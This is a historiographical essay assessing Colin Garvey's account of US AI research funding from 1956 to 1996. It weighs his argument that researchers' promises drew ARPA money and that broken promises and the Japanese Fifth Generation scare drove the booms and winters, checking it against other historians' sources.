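# Colin Garvey's history of broken AI promises in the USA, 1956–1996

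## The essay and its argument about promises and threats

*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) is a short history of artificial intelligence (AI) research in the United States from 1956 to 1996. Its author, Colin Garvey, was then a doctoral student at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. AI became a named field at a small conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Since then it has gone through booms, when hopes were high and funding was generous, and "AI winters", when both were low. Garvey tells this history through leading researchers' predictions about what AI would become. He argues that these predictions attracted funding, and that the failure to fulfill them drove it away.

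The essay appeared on 12 March 2018 in *Technology's Stories*, the free online magazine of the Society for the History of Technology, whose scholarly journal is *Technology and Culture*. On the magazine's *About Us* page, the society describes its aim as a "usable past", meaning history that helps readers make sense of present technology. The Business History Conference (2018), in a notice headed *Resource*, called the magazine a blog. Garvey had given the paper under almost the same title at the society's Philadelphia meeting in October 2017. According to Stanford HAI's profile, *Shunryu Colin Garvey*, his history of American AI won the society's prize for the best early-career paper. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists the essay under online publications, separately from his peer-reviewed articles. The essay is a sketch for general readers and passes quickly over steps that a journal article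 would have to document.

Garvey trained in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. STS scholars explain how a new machine came about partly by asking who paid for it, who decided what it was for, and what people said to win support. So a forecast about AI interests Garvey mostly for what it got people to do before they knew whether it would come true. His first degree was partly in Japanese, he translated scientific articles as a graduate student, and in 2015, two years before the paper on American AI, he spoke to the society about Japan's 1980s computing programme.

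### The argument in five steps

Garvey's case runs as follows.

1. **Promises win money.** In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, announced that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the US Defense Department set up in 1958, took notice and paid for AI research on a new scale.
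2. **Broken promises destroy credibility.** The machines did not arrive. ARPA cut its funding in the early 1970s, and AI researchers lost what Garvey, following Nietzsche, treats as something people have to earn: the right to make promises.
3. **A foreign threat replaces the promise.** In the early 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, once Simon's student, told Americans that Japan's national computing programme, the Fifth Generation project, would capture AI and the world economy with it. The American and European governments responded with large programmes of their own.
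4. **The threat proves empty.** Japan did not come to dominate the world through AI, and its economy collapsed in the early 1990s.
5. **A second bust follows.** Expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules from human specialists to one narrow field, disappointed the companies that bought them. By the mid-1990s AI was once more in a winter.

The link between the last two steps of the argument is weak, because fear of Japan may explain why money came in but does little to explain why it left. By Garvey's own dates, the second boom was already faltering in the late 1980s, when the Japanese programme still had years to run and the Japanese economy had not yet collapsed. The commercial expert system failed first. It was "a product that did not perform as promised", in a phrase Garvey quotes from the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, so the second bust was another broken promise.

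### Three booms, and who counted them

Garvey borrows the division into booms from Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for English readers, Matsuo (2015) puts the first boom in the 1960s, the second in the 1980s and the start of the third around 2010. Garvey starts the first a little earlier, in the late 1950s.

Garvey looked to Japan because, he complains, most histories of AI come from insiders and developers, and usually from a narrowly American point of view. He cites books by Pamela McCorduck, Daniel Crevier, Rodney Brooks and Nils Nilsson. The complaint is fair, since Brooks and Nilsson were prominent AI researchers, and McCorduck went on to write the main book on the Japanese threat with Feigenbaum. But turning to Matsuo addresses only the American bias, because he is also an insider. The article in which he counts the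 booms promotes AI as a way to revive manufacturing in Japan, which he places in the "second pack" behind the United States.

The insiders may also have shaped the story. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, Thomas Haigh observed that scientists who write history usually focus on ideas and leave the money to historians, whereas AI's insiders built their histories around shifts in government funding. Haigh thinks the AI winter of the 1970s never happened. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh allows that a few elite laboratories may have suffered, and adds that people from those laboratories were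 the most likely to write the memoirs. In his next column, he recognizes only one AI winter, a two-decade slump after the 1980s bubble burst.

Membership figures measure interest, though, and a field can gain members while its richest laboratories lose their contracts. Garvey's first bust is therefore still compatible with Haigh's numbers, but only as an event in the finances of a few places. That is enough to support an argument about promises to ARPA, but not one about AI research as a whole.

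Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, reject the rise-and-fall story. In their view, doubt and enthusiasm have coexisted since the start, and popular science magazines of the 1960s carried both. Garvey's own examples support this. The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked Simon and Newell in print in 1958, within months of their article, and the AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in the year it came out. Both men were right about the overstatement, but the funding did not stop in either case. If lost credibility ended the booms, Garvey needs to explain why good criticism did so little damage for so long, but the essay does not address this.

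Garvey wrote in 2018 that busts had always followed booms, which was true of the two booms that had ended by then. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in its *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, counts the same three booms as Garvey but adds a fourth, which began in 2022 with no winter between it and the third.

### Promises, predictions and warnings

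The essay's title draws on the philosophical idea of an illocutionary act, which is what a speaker does in saying something, such as ordering, betting or apologising. Garvey counts promising among these acts and defines it as committing oneself to a future course of action. He takes the definition from *Promises, threats, and the foundations of speech act theory*, in which Blanco Salgueiro argues that promises and threats are much the same kind of act.

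The useful distinction here comes from Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). A "representative", such as a report or a prediction, commits the speaker to the truth of some proposition p. A "commissive", such as a promise or a vow, commits the speaker S to doing some action A. In Searle's notation:

- representative: ⊢ ↓ B(p)
- commissive: C ↑ I(S does A)

The signs ⊢ and C mark the two kinds of act, B is the belief the speaker expresses, and I is the intention. The downward arrow means that the words have to match the world, and the upward arrow means that the world has to match the words. Searle illustrates the arrows with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical. If the detective notices that he wrote "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list,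 but a shopper who gets home with pork chops instead of bacon cannot fix his mistake by changing his list.

When a prediction fails, the forecaster revises it and perhaps loses some credibility, but has not broken a promise.

Simon and Newell called their statements predictions, and by Searle's test they were right. The subject of their chess sentence is a digital computer, and the sentence committed them to a belief about the next ten years but not to any action. Even the example Garvey invented to explain promising, "We can make machines that play chess, I promise", is a claim about ability, in which "I promise" means roughly "believe me".

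Wording does not settle the question, however. "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts*, could be a prediction, an order or a threat. Kissine (2008), in *From predictions to promises*, gives Garvey a possible defence. Kissine argues that hearers normally take a prediction about the speaker's own actions as a promise, so "I'll proof-read your paper for tomorrow" binds the speaker without any further formula. The outcome has to depend on the speaker, though, and matter to the hearer. A convict cannot promise to serve the five years that a judge has just imposed. Simon and Newell were working on programs of this kind themselves, and a military funder might well have made plans around what they said. But their forecast was at most partly a promise, because it covered any computer that anyone might build. IBM built the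 machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Grant proposals are a better place to look for real promises, because applicants say in them what they will do. Hans Moravec, a well-known AI scientist whom Garvey quotes, remembered researchers who had promised ARPA too much and felt they could not promise less the next time. Garvey cites none of the proposals. Haigh describes ARPA as funding well-connected groups without asking them to commit to specific deliverables. Only the proposals and contracts could show how much anyone formally committed to do in the 1960s.

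The word "threat" fits even less well. Searle groups threatening with promising because both express an intention to act, and Kissine holds that threats bind as firmly as promises because people who never carry out their threats also lose their reputation. Garvey relies on this likeness when he writes that "a threat is just as good as a promise". But Feigenbaum warned Americans about what Japan was going to do and advised them how to respond, rather than threatening anyone, and this did not oblige him to do anything. English uses "threat" both for the act of threatening and for a danger, as in the threat of flooding, and Garvey shifts from the first sense to the second. Only the Japanese government committed itself, since it announced and funded a programme for Japanese society.

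The correction helps the argument. If threats bound a speaker in the way promises do, researchers who had lost the right to promise would also have lost the right to threaten, and the third step could not have happened. A warning about a rival requires less credibility than a promise because the rival, not the speaker, has to deliver. If nothing comes of it, the failure is attributed to the rival. Garvey reports something close to this in the 1990s, when American computer scientists dismissed the Japanese programme as a failure and nobody held the American and European programmes to the same standard.

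In a loose sense, "promise" and "threat" both mean a public statement about the future that affects where money goes. This is closer to the approach of Garvey's real model, the anthropologist Mike Fortun, whose 2008 book *Promising Genomics* uses the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics to examine how promises helped build genetics into a business. The historical claims can all be stated in these terms. But calling a promise "broken" then no longer implies blame by itself, since a forecaster who was wrong in good faith has betrayed no one. Searle's philosophy can't establish causes either, because it separates the act of promising from its effects on hearers. Showing that a given statement led ARPA to provide money requires evidence about ARPA.

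### What the evidence can bear

In his 43 notes, Garvey mostly cites three kinds of material. The first is statements published at the time, such as Simon and Newell's article, Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, and the attacks on both. The second is personal recollections, with Moravec's taken from Crevier's history and Feigenbaum's from an oral history that Nilsson recorded in 2007. The third is earlier histories, chiefly McCorduck's, Paul Edwards's study of computing in the Cold War, and Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's book on DARPA's 1980s programme. Garvey relies a good deal on Crevier, McCorduck and Nilsson, although he lists all three among the insider historians he warns against.

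These sources are good evidence of what people said but much weaker evidence of what effect their statements had. For the claim that Simon and Newell's predictions led ARPA to fund AI, Garvey's note cites a single page of Edwards. Garvey gives round totals for the national programmes of the 1980s but compiles no year-by-year record of AI spending in either boom. Without one, a reader cannot check whether spending rose after the promises and fell after the disappointments, or whether AI lost more funding than other military-funded research in the same years.

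Garvey ends the essay by suggesting that the Chinese threat now driving the third boom may have more substance than the Japanese one did, though he says that only time will tell. His proposals for governing AI are in other papers, not in this essay.

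## The first boom: predictions and military money, 1956–1974

The predictions that open Garvey's history come from an after-dinner speech. Simon gave it in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, six weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He and Newell published the text jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as scheduling a factory, and the speech was about decisions that its methods could not yet handle.

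Simon and Newell called a problem well structured if someone can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known method with a feasible amount of computing. Most executive decisions don't fit this definition. In their example, a manager drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than numbers. People handle such problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often work but sometimes fail. Simon told the audience that programmers could now give computers heuristics too.

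The evidence was a handful of programs. The Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell wrote with the programmer Clifford Shaw, found proofs in symbolic logic. Another program learned to tell the letters O and A apart, another designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint that "a competent judge" told Simon was aesthetically interesting. Simon called his claims "very strong assertions" and warned that there were still very few successful programs. These caveats appear in the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), but not in Garvey's essay.

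### Four predictions and their fate

Simon then made four predictions for the next ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reproduced them in full eight years later in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a hostile review of the field. Garvey quotes three of them and shortens two. In full, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that it would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Garvey quotes only "write music" from the second, which by Simon's account the machine in Illinois was already doing. Garvey leaves out the prediction that psychologists would come to state most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

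| Prediction | Deadline | When met |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | November 1967 | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | November 1967 | Arguably 1996 (Robbins conjecture) |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | November 1967 | Disputed |
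| Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs | November 1967 | Partly, from the late 1970s |

An early claim of success for the theorem prediction was wrong. A reviewer praised a geometry program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The result was certainly new, though its importance is debatable. Human mathematicians had already conjectured it, but this does not disqualify the proof, because Simon and Newell used "discover" for what the Logic Theorist did, and it found proofs of theorems that people already knew.

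Simon's prediction about music is hard to judge because it depended on the opinion of critics, and he did not say how many of them would have to agree. The amount of music computers now produce therefore does not settle the question. Sandberg (1997) suggested on a mailing list that the composer David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence might have at least partly met the prediction. Cope (1999) complained that listeners and critics kept changing their criteria for judging the program's output. The critic Norman Lebrecht (2009) heard ten samples of Cope's later computer music and was relieved to find them derivative.

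The psychology prediction is the hardest to judge because its second half is so vague. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a natural home for the new approach, was still not running any simulations of thinking in 1969. Debugging and maintenance took up 56 of its computer's 83 working hours a week. Simon recalled that even at his university, most of the psychologists he tried to recruit "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared". Psychologists took up the idea of the mind as a computer from the late 1970s, once they had personal computers. Checking whether "most theories" ever took that form would require a count that nobody seems to have made.

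### Bellman's objection

The mathematician Bellman attacked the article within months. He worked at RAND, the think tank that the Air Force had set up after the Second World War, where Simon and Newell had developed the Logic Theorist. *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958) began by offering would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions."

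Garvey presents Bellman as objecting to fantastic promises in a scientific journal. That was part of his objection, since he called the statements "not scientific writing". But in the sentence that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, he called it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean for a machine. This objection to the vocabulary would have applied even if a computer had won the chess title on schedule.

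In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell understood their critics to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They defended their vocabulary, saying they meant by their words exactly what people mean when they apply the same words to humans. They answered the charge of irresponsibility by claiming a duty to give warning. In a passage Garvey quotes, they said they wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders" to take an interest in changes they thought were only ten years away.

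### Did the predictions bring ARPA's money?

Garvey borrows the word "induce" but changes who did what. In his account, the statements "successfully induced the newly-formed ARPA" to watch AI closely and to begin funding Simon, Newell and others at unprecedented levels. This is hard to reconcile with the dates. ARPA did not exist when Simon spoke, and it did not open the Information Processing Techniques Office, which would fund AI, until 1962. Everett's *A Protean Technology*, an article in the agency's anniversary publication, dates its work on AI from 1963, when more than half of Simon's ten years had passed.

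Simon and Newell also had military money before they made any predictions. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist through RAND. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research continued to support most of their work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, until the early 1960s. The Dartmouth conference of 1956 was cheaper and received $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation.

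The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, first director of ARPA's computing office, started the agency's funding of AI. In a 1960 paper, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI predictions, he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He wanted to use the interval, which he said might last 10 years or 500, to build computers that worked in partnership with people. In 1964 he justified AI research to the agency as a key to better military command and control. ARPA was therefore acting on a promise of sorts from Licklider himself, though a much more cautious one than Simon's.

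He also had friends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had taught. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and that Carnegie was "not initially in the same league". The National Research Council ranks Carnegie higher, as one of the first two academic centres along with MIT, but describes its research before 1962 as modest compared with what followed. The only early sum the Council gives is for MIT, where Project MAC, a programme on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, or roughly $770,000, with few specific objectives attached. If the predictions of 1957 had drawn ARPA in, one would expect the two men who made them to have been given priority for its money.

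Newell's recollection supports this. In 1984 he wrote that ARPA's support, "or anything similar, had not been in our wildest imaginings". IBM's researchers had helped to organise the Dartmouth conference and knew the hopes of the field as well as anyone, yet around 1960 an internal IBM report came out strongly against broad support for AI.

The optimism is still relevant. Haigh, who is critical of Garvey's chronology, thinks that hype gave AI a high profile with military sponsors, and that the field's health depended on persuading rich backers that spectacular success was close. The predictions probably helped make AI look like something a defence agency ought to own. But the timing, the distribution of the money and Licklider's stated reasons all count against the claim that the predictions induced ARPA to fund it.

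### Belief, salesmanship and the fear for jobs

Reading the predictions as bids for money also overlooks the possibility that Simon and Newell believed them. Muehlhauser concluded from the original sources that some of the earliest researchers did expect human-level machines within a couple of decades. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and added that he believed Simon's group agreed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, five years after Simon's deadline, 27% still expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, and they had no contract to win by answering. The psychology prediction would also have been an unlikely way to attract a military sponsor. Decades later, in letters to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon was still insisting that his programs were psychological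 theories in the full sense.

Some of the best-known evidence of hype is weaker than it looks. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

Sincerity excuses only the forecasts, and Dreyfus had a more serious complaint about how Simon and his colleagues reported what their programs could already do. In 1958 they announced a chess-playing program, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. By Dreyfus's account they said nothing about such defeats, and Simon's next publication on chess announced a program for "highly creative" endgames, without stressing that it handled only positions in which one side keeps giving check. A funder who relied on these announcements would have had more reason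 to complain than one who relied on a ten-year forecast. Dreyfus was an unsympathetic critic, but he also credited Newell with rare candour for a 1962 paper admitting that most of the basic problems in organising their programs were unsolved.

The public saw the optimism as a threat to jobs. Commentators in the 1960s called the replacement of workers by computers and automatic machines "cybernation", a blend of "cybernetics" and "automation". Garvey notes that the Labor Department listed over 800 publications on the effects of automation and related technology from 1956 to 1963. President Johnson received a petition on the subject in 1964 from a group called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, and later that year he set up a national commission. Garvey says the AI pioneers' statements contributed directly to the alarm.

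Simon certainly gave people grounds for fear. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do", though, as Muehlhauser points out, he added that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But most of the 800 publications concerned automation in general, and the list begins a year before Simon's speech. Garvey also attributes the fading of the fear to AI's failure to deliver. American unemployment fell below 4% in the mid-1960s, which seems to me enough to explain it.

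### The cuts of the 1970s

Garvey's account of the end of the boom relies on Hans Moravec, who described the spiral of ever-larger promises to the historian Daniel Crevier. Moravec said that ARPA officials felt duped, decided to teach some researchers a lesson, and cut contracts of two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". Crevier published this account in 1993, some twenty years after the events. Moravec was born in 1948 and was still at school when ARPA began funding AI, so he cannot have had first-hand knowledge of the earliest proposals.

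Patrick Winston of MIT gives Moravec some support. He told *Fortune* in 1982, as quoted by Muehlhauser, that AI researchers had once found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". But Winston was describing a time when funding was already hard to get. Moravec says exaggeration led to the cuts, while in Winston's account the shortage of money came first and produced the exaggeration. Both could be true of different years, and only dated proposals would show which came first.

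Congress's Mansfield Amendment limited the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" use in specific military functions. It was a response to the Vietnam War and public unease about the military's hold on university science, not to AI research. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, but the National Research Council puts the amendment in 1969, and KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an online teaching text, identifies it as section 203 of a law of 19 November 1969. Congress later softened and even repealed the wording, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, but the pressure for applied work at ARPA continued. The earlier date means that this pressure began before the funding cuts Garvey describes.

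It is unclear how much money AI then lost. The National Research Council contradicts Moravec, saying that the flow of ARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", though demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. The council's historians admit that they made little use of the agencies' own records, and their year-by-year figures for AI spending start only in 1984. A yearly total would be hard to construct for most of the 1960s, because much of the AI money sat inside larger programmes such as Project MAC. ARPA created a formal AI programme, with its own budget line, only after Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office in 1969. Officials then had to defend AI by name, so researchers could feel under pressure before they lost any money.

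The clearest funding losses were in robotics. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for his country's research council that was especially harsh about robots. The Defense Department responded by convening a panel on ARPA's own programme, and money moved out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. Moravec, a roboticist, remembered contracts being cut to almost nothing, which may be accurate for the part of the field he knew best.

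This also helps explain how Haigh can deny that there was a first AI winter. By 1978 one in eleven members of the Association for Computing Machinery belonged to SIGART, the group whose growth he cites. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Each person counts equally in these figures, while a budget total depends mostly on three or four laboratories with expensive computers. Membership could also have kept rising for years after a real cut, because ARPA's money in the 1960s trained graduate students who later took AI to other universities.

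Even insiders disagree about the mood at the time. Nils Nilsson, whose history Garvey lists among the insider accounts, called the period from roughly 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes" and thought the promise of applications had sustained overall funding. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at the MIT laboratory in 1974, though the problems looked harder a few years later.

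Garvey's claim that disappointment with AI made ARPA a more demanding patron in the 1970s is well supported, but his claim that researchers' promises "were no longer worth anything" does not fit what ARPA did. Simon's deadline passed in November 1967 with none of the four predictions met, yet in 1971 Roberts still committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand speech. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but an advisory board that included Newell persuaded him to settle for 1,000, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The researchers were promising less than the funder asked for, the reverse of Moravec's spiral. One of the resulting systems, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, came close to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had fully agreed in advance how to test the systems, some ARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency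 ended it without funding the planned second phase.

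## The second boom: expert systems and the fear of Japan, 1975–1996

In the mid-1970s, while ARPA was losing patience with speech recognition, Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford was getting useful results from much narrower programs. Feigenbaum had given up on his teacher Simon's search for general problem-solving methods. He thought a program's power came mostly from the knowledge it contained about one subject, such as the structure of chemical compounds or the treatment of blood infections. These programs were the first expert systems, and companies were using them before most Americans had heard of the Japanese project that Garvey puts at the centre of the second boom.

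### How an expert system works

Besides its if-then rules, an expert system has an inference engine, a general program that links the rules together and contains no knowledge of the subject. Here are three simplified rules, invented for illustration, for reading a spirometer, a machine that measures breathing:

1. If the patient blows out less than 70% of a full breath in the first second, then the airways are obstructed.
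2. If the airways are obstructed, and an inhaled drug largely clears them, then the obstruction is reversible.
3. If the obstruction is reversible, and the patient has attacks at night, then asthma is likely.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has asthma. The engine looks for a rule whose conclusion is asthma and finds rule 3, which depends on whether the obstruction is reversible. Rule 2 can establish reversibility, but only if the airways are obstructed, which rule 1 determines from the spirometer reading. Other systems work in the opposite direction, starting from the facts and applying every rule that fits.

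A "knowledge engineer" interviews a specialist to get the rules, then runs them on test cases. If the program diagnoses asthma in a patient who has bronchitis, the engineer can follow the chain back to the faulty rule and ask the specialist what is missing from it. Haigh describes this routine in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, his column on the 1980s for *Communications of the ACM*.

Because the engine is separate from the rules, people can reuse it with different rules. Stanford researchers took the medical rules out of MYCIN, their program for blood infections, and called what remained EMYCIN, for "empty" or "essential" MYCIN. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum recalled that he and a colleague, Penny Nii, used it to build a good program for diagnosing lung disease within a month, after a handful of sessions with one specialist. Stanford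 was soon mailing out hundreds of copies of EMYCIN on tape. A month was fast, but it did not include the work of keeping the rules up to date.

The best-known commercial system, XCON, shows what that work could involve. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which began using it in 1980. It turned a customer's order for a VAX computer into a complete list of compatible parts, and its first release had 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, Haigh reports, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the systems saved if DEC's claim was roughly right. As a computer company, DEC could find such people. But an insurer or oil company that bought a system to save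 on experts had to hire other experts to maintain it, at wages the boom had pushed up.

### What Japan planned

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in April 1982, after three years of study and well over a hundred committee meetings. The name came from classifying computers by their components: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips with very large numbers of circuits. MITI's planners wanted the next generation to differ in how it worked as well as in its components. Its basic operation would be a logical inference, like the step from one spirometer rule to the next, and about a thousand processors would work in parallel. The target was between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, according to project researcher Koichi Furukawa, whose account Kahaner (1993) relays in *Fifth Generation Computer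 System (FGCS) summary*. The researchers started from Prolog, a European language in which programs consist of facts and rules.

Garvey gives the budget as $500 million, but his source is a planning report from 1981, before MITI had secured the money. By Furukawa's account, MITI spent about 54 billion yen over 11 years, which Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts to $417 million. Any dollar figure depends on which date's exchange rate is used, because the yen roughly doubled in value over the period. The first three years cost about 8 billion yen, or some $33 million at the exchange rates of the time. So when American alarm was at its height, Japan was spending about $11 million a year on the project, which had about 40 staff on loan from industry. In 2007, Feigenbaum remembered the project's total as about $1 billion.

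In *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (*Pacific Historical Review*, 2019), Garvey found that the project had no plans for commercial technologies, although American experts portrayed it as an economic threat. Furukawa's account supports him, describing a debate among Japanese officials over whether national computing projects should stop trying to catch up with foreign industry and start contributing to world science. Tech Monitor reported that, for the project's final stage, MITI offered foreign companies free access to its patents.

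A project without a product can still have a commercial purpose. The computer scientist Brian Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, argued that chipmakers were heading for a surplus that only households could absorb, and that households would not buy computers until they were much easier to use. On this reading, speech recognition and expert knowledge were meant to open a mass market. Gaines inferred this from the economics of chips rather than from MITI's papers, so it is only a plausible motive. He also noticed that American newspapers were confusing the Fifth Generation with a separate MITI project, begun in January 1982, to build very fast scientific computers. That project did threaten American manufacturers such as Cray.

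The Japanese had also made large claims themselves, so Feigenbaum did not have to invent the project's ambition. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired its main committee, wrote that the new systems' intelligence would "match that of a human being".

### Feigenbaum's warning

Feigenbaum gave an invited keynote when MITI presented the plans in Tokyo in October 1981. According to Garvey, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration, then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. He gave so many lectures that his doctor told him to travel less. He also persuaded the writer Pamela McCorduck to turn the lectures into a book, *The Fifth Generation* (1983), which by his count sold about 500,000 copies, including unauthorised translations. Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued as follows:

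1. Computers are making knowledge a more important source of wealth than land or raw materials.
2. Japan has few natural resources, so it has to dominate computing and build a "knowledge industry".
3. The Fifth Generation project is its attempt to do this, and so to become the world's leading industrial power.
4. If it succeeds, the United States will become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".
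5. Americans therefore need a large, concentrated project of their own, for their defence as well as their prosperity.

The argument depends on inferring Japan's intentions from its needs. A country without oil or iron might well want a knowledge industry, but it could build one without dominating any other country's. The existence of a plan also doesn't show how large the threat was, especially when the plan relied on solving problems nobody had yet solved.

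Garvey thinks Feigenbaum used Japan to rescue a field that was "starved of funding" and could no longer make promises. Feigenbaum's oral history, which Garvey cites for much of this story, contradicts the claim about funding. In it, Feigenbaum said that DARPA had funded his project "very strongly" all along, that its contract helped to pay for his encyclopedia of AI, and that he did not have to show what each dollar did for defence. He may still have wanted much more money, but he was campaigning from one of the best-supported laboratories in the country, when expert systems were already attracting private investors.

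### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

The most hostile response was a review by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT in *The New York Review of Books* of 27 October 1983. Garvey cites the review because it compares Japan's aims with what Simon and Newell had claimed in 1958. Weizenbaum expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and he thought the prospects for machine judgement and understanding were "very dim".

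Most of the review was about other objections. Weizenbaum was appalled by Feigenbaum and McCorduck's idea of a "geriatric robot" that would listen for ever to an old person's stories, because it would replace human company with a machine that pretended to care. He pointed out that they promised "other compelling reasons" besides defence for an American project, then gave none in the remaining forty pages. He wrote that students in AI laboratories ought to know that their work would probably end up in weapons. He also challenged the book's scholarship. It mentioned a long published argument by the mathematician John von Neumann that computers would never be intelligent, but Weizenbaum knew of no such work and asked where it was.

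Feigenbaum and McCorduck's reply, printed that December, was a string of jokes. They said work on the robot had stopped so they could build Weizenbaum an expert system for recognising a send-up. Weizenbaum pointed out in his answer that they had not named the von Neumann text.

John McCarthy, who named AI and, like Feigenbaum, worked at Stanford, made a more useful criticism in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written for the magazine *Reason*. He agreed that the Japanese could build fast logic machines, which he called straightforward engineering, but he argued that common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the Japanese institute, he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one".

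McCarthy thought an American copy would have the same defect. The Apollo programme could cut everything outside its plan because its engineers knew from the start roughly how to reach the Moon, but an AI programme run this way might cut research that turned out to matter. He noted that in 1960 the government had refused to support the approach that led to modern integrated circuits. He wanted funders to judge proposals that researchers thought up themselves. In a note he left out of the review, he remarked that journalists hold readers' attention by threatening them with death.

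### Did the book produce the American response?

Garvey writes that the United States responded "within months" with two programmes. But one of them, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), was older than the book. American computer and chip companies formed this research consortium in 1982 in response to what they had heard from Tokyo. The engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* called it the "most direct business counter" to the Japanese project. Feigenbaum himself said that he could not take credit for all the activity that led to it.

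The Strategic Computing Initiative did come later. McCarthy was making notes for his review in June 1983, and DARPA's plan for the programme, *Strategic Computing* (1983), is dated 28 October. The idea was older. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman trace it to Robert Kahn, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 and had won back some of its lost budget before Japan's announcement in October 1981. Kahn believed that computers would have revolutionary effects and that several technologies were ready to leave the laboratory. The announcement gave him another reason to act. Roland and Shiman also describe the programme as a source of patronage for the researchers Kahn regarded as his professional family.

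Kahn still needed Congress to fund the plan. Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in July 1981, promoted it by tying it to President Reagan's military build-up and to congressional worries about Japan. The book may have helped persuade Congress. Feigenbaum claimed in 2007 that it had "a huge influence" because it got congressional staff behind the programme, and he remembered Senator Jeff Bingaman and his staff coming to ask whether Japan was a real problem.

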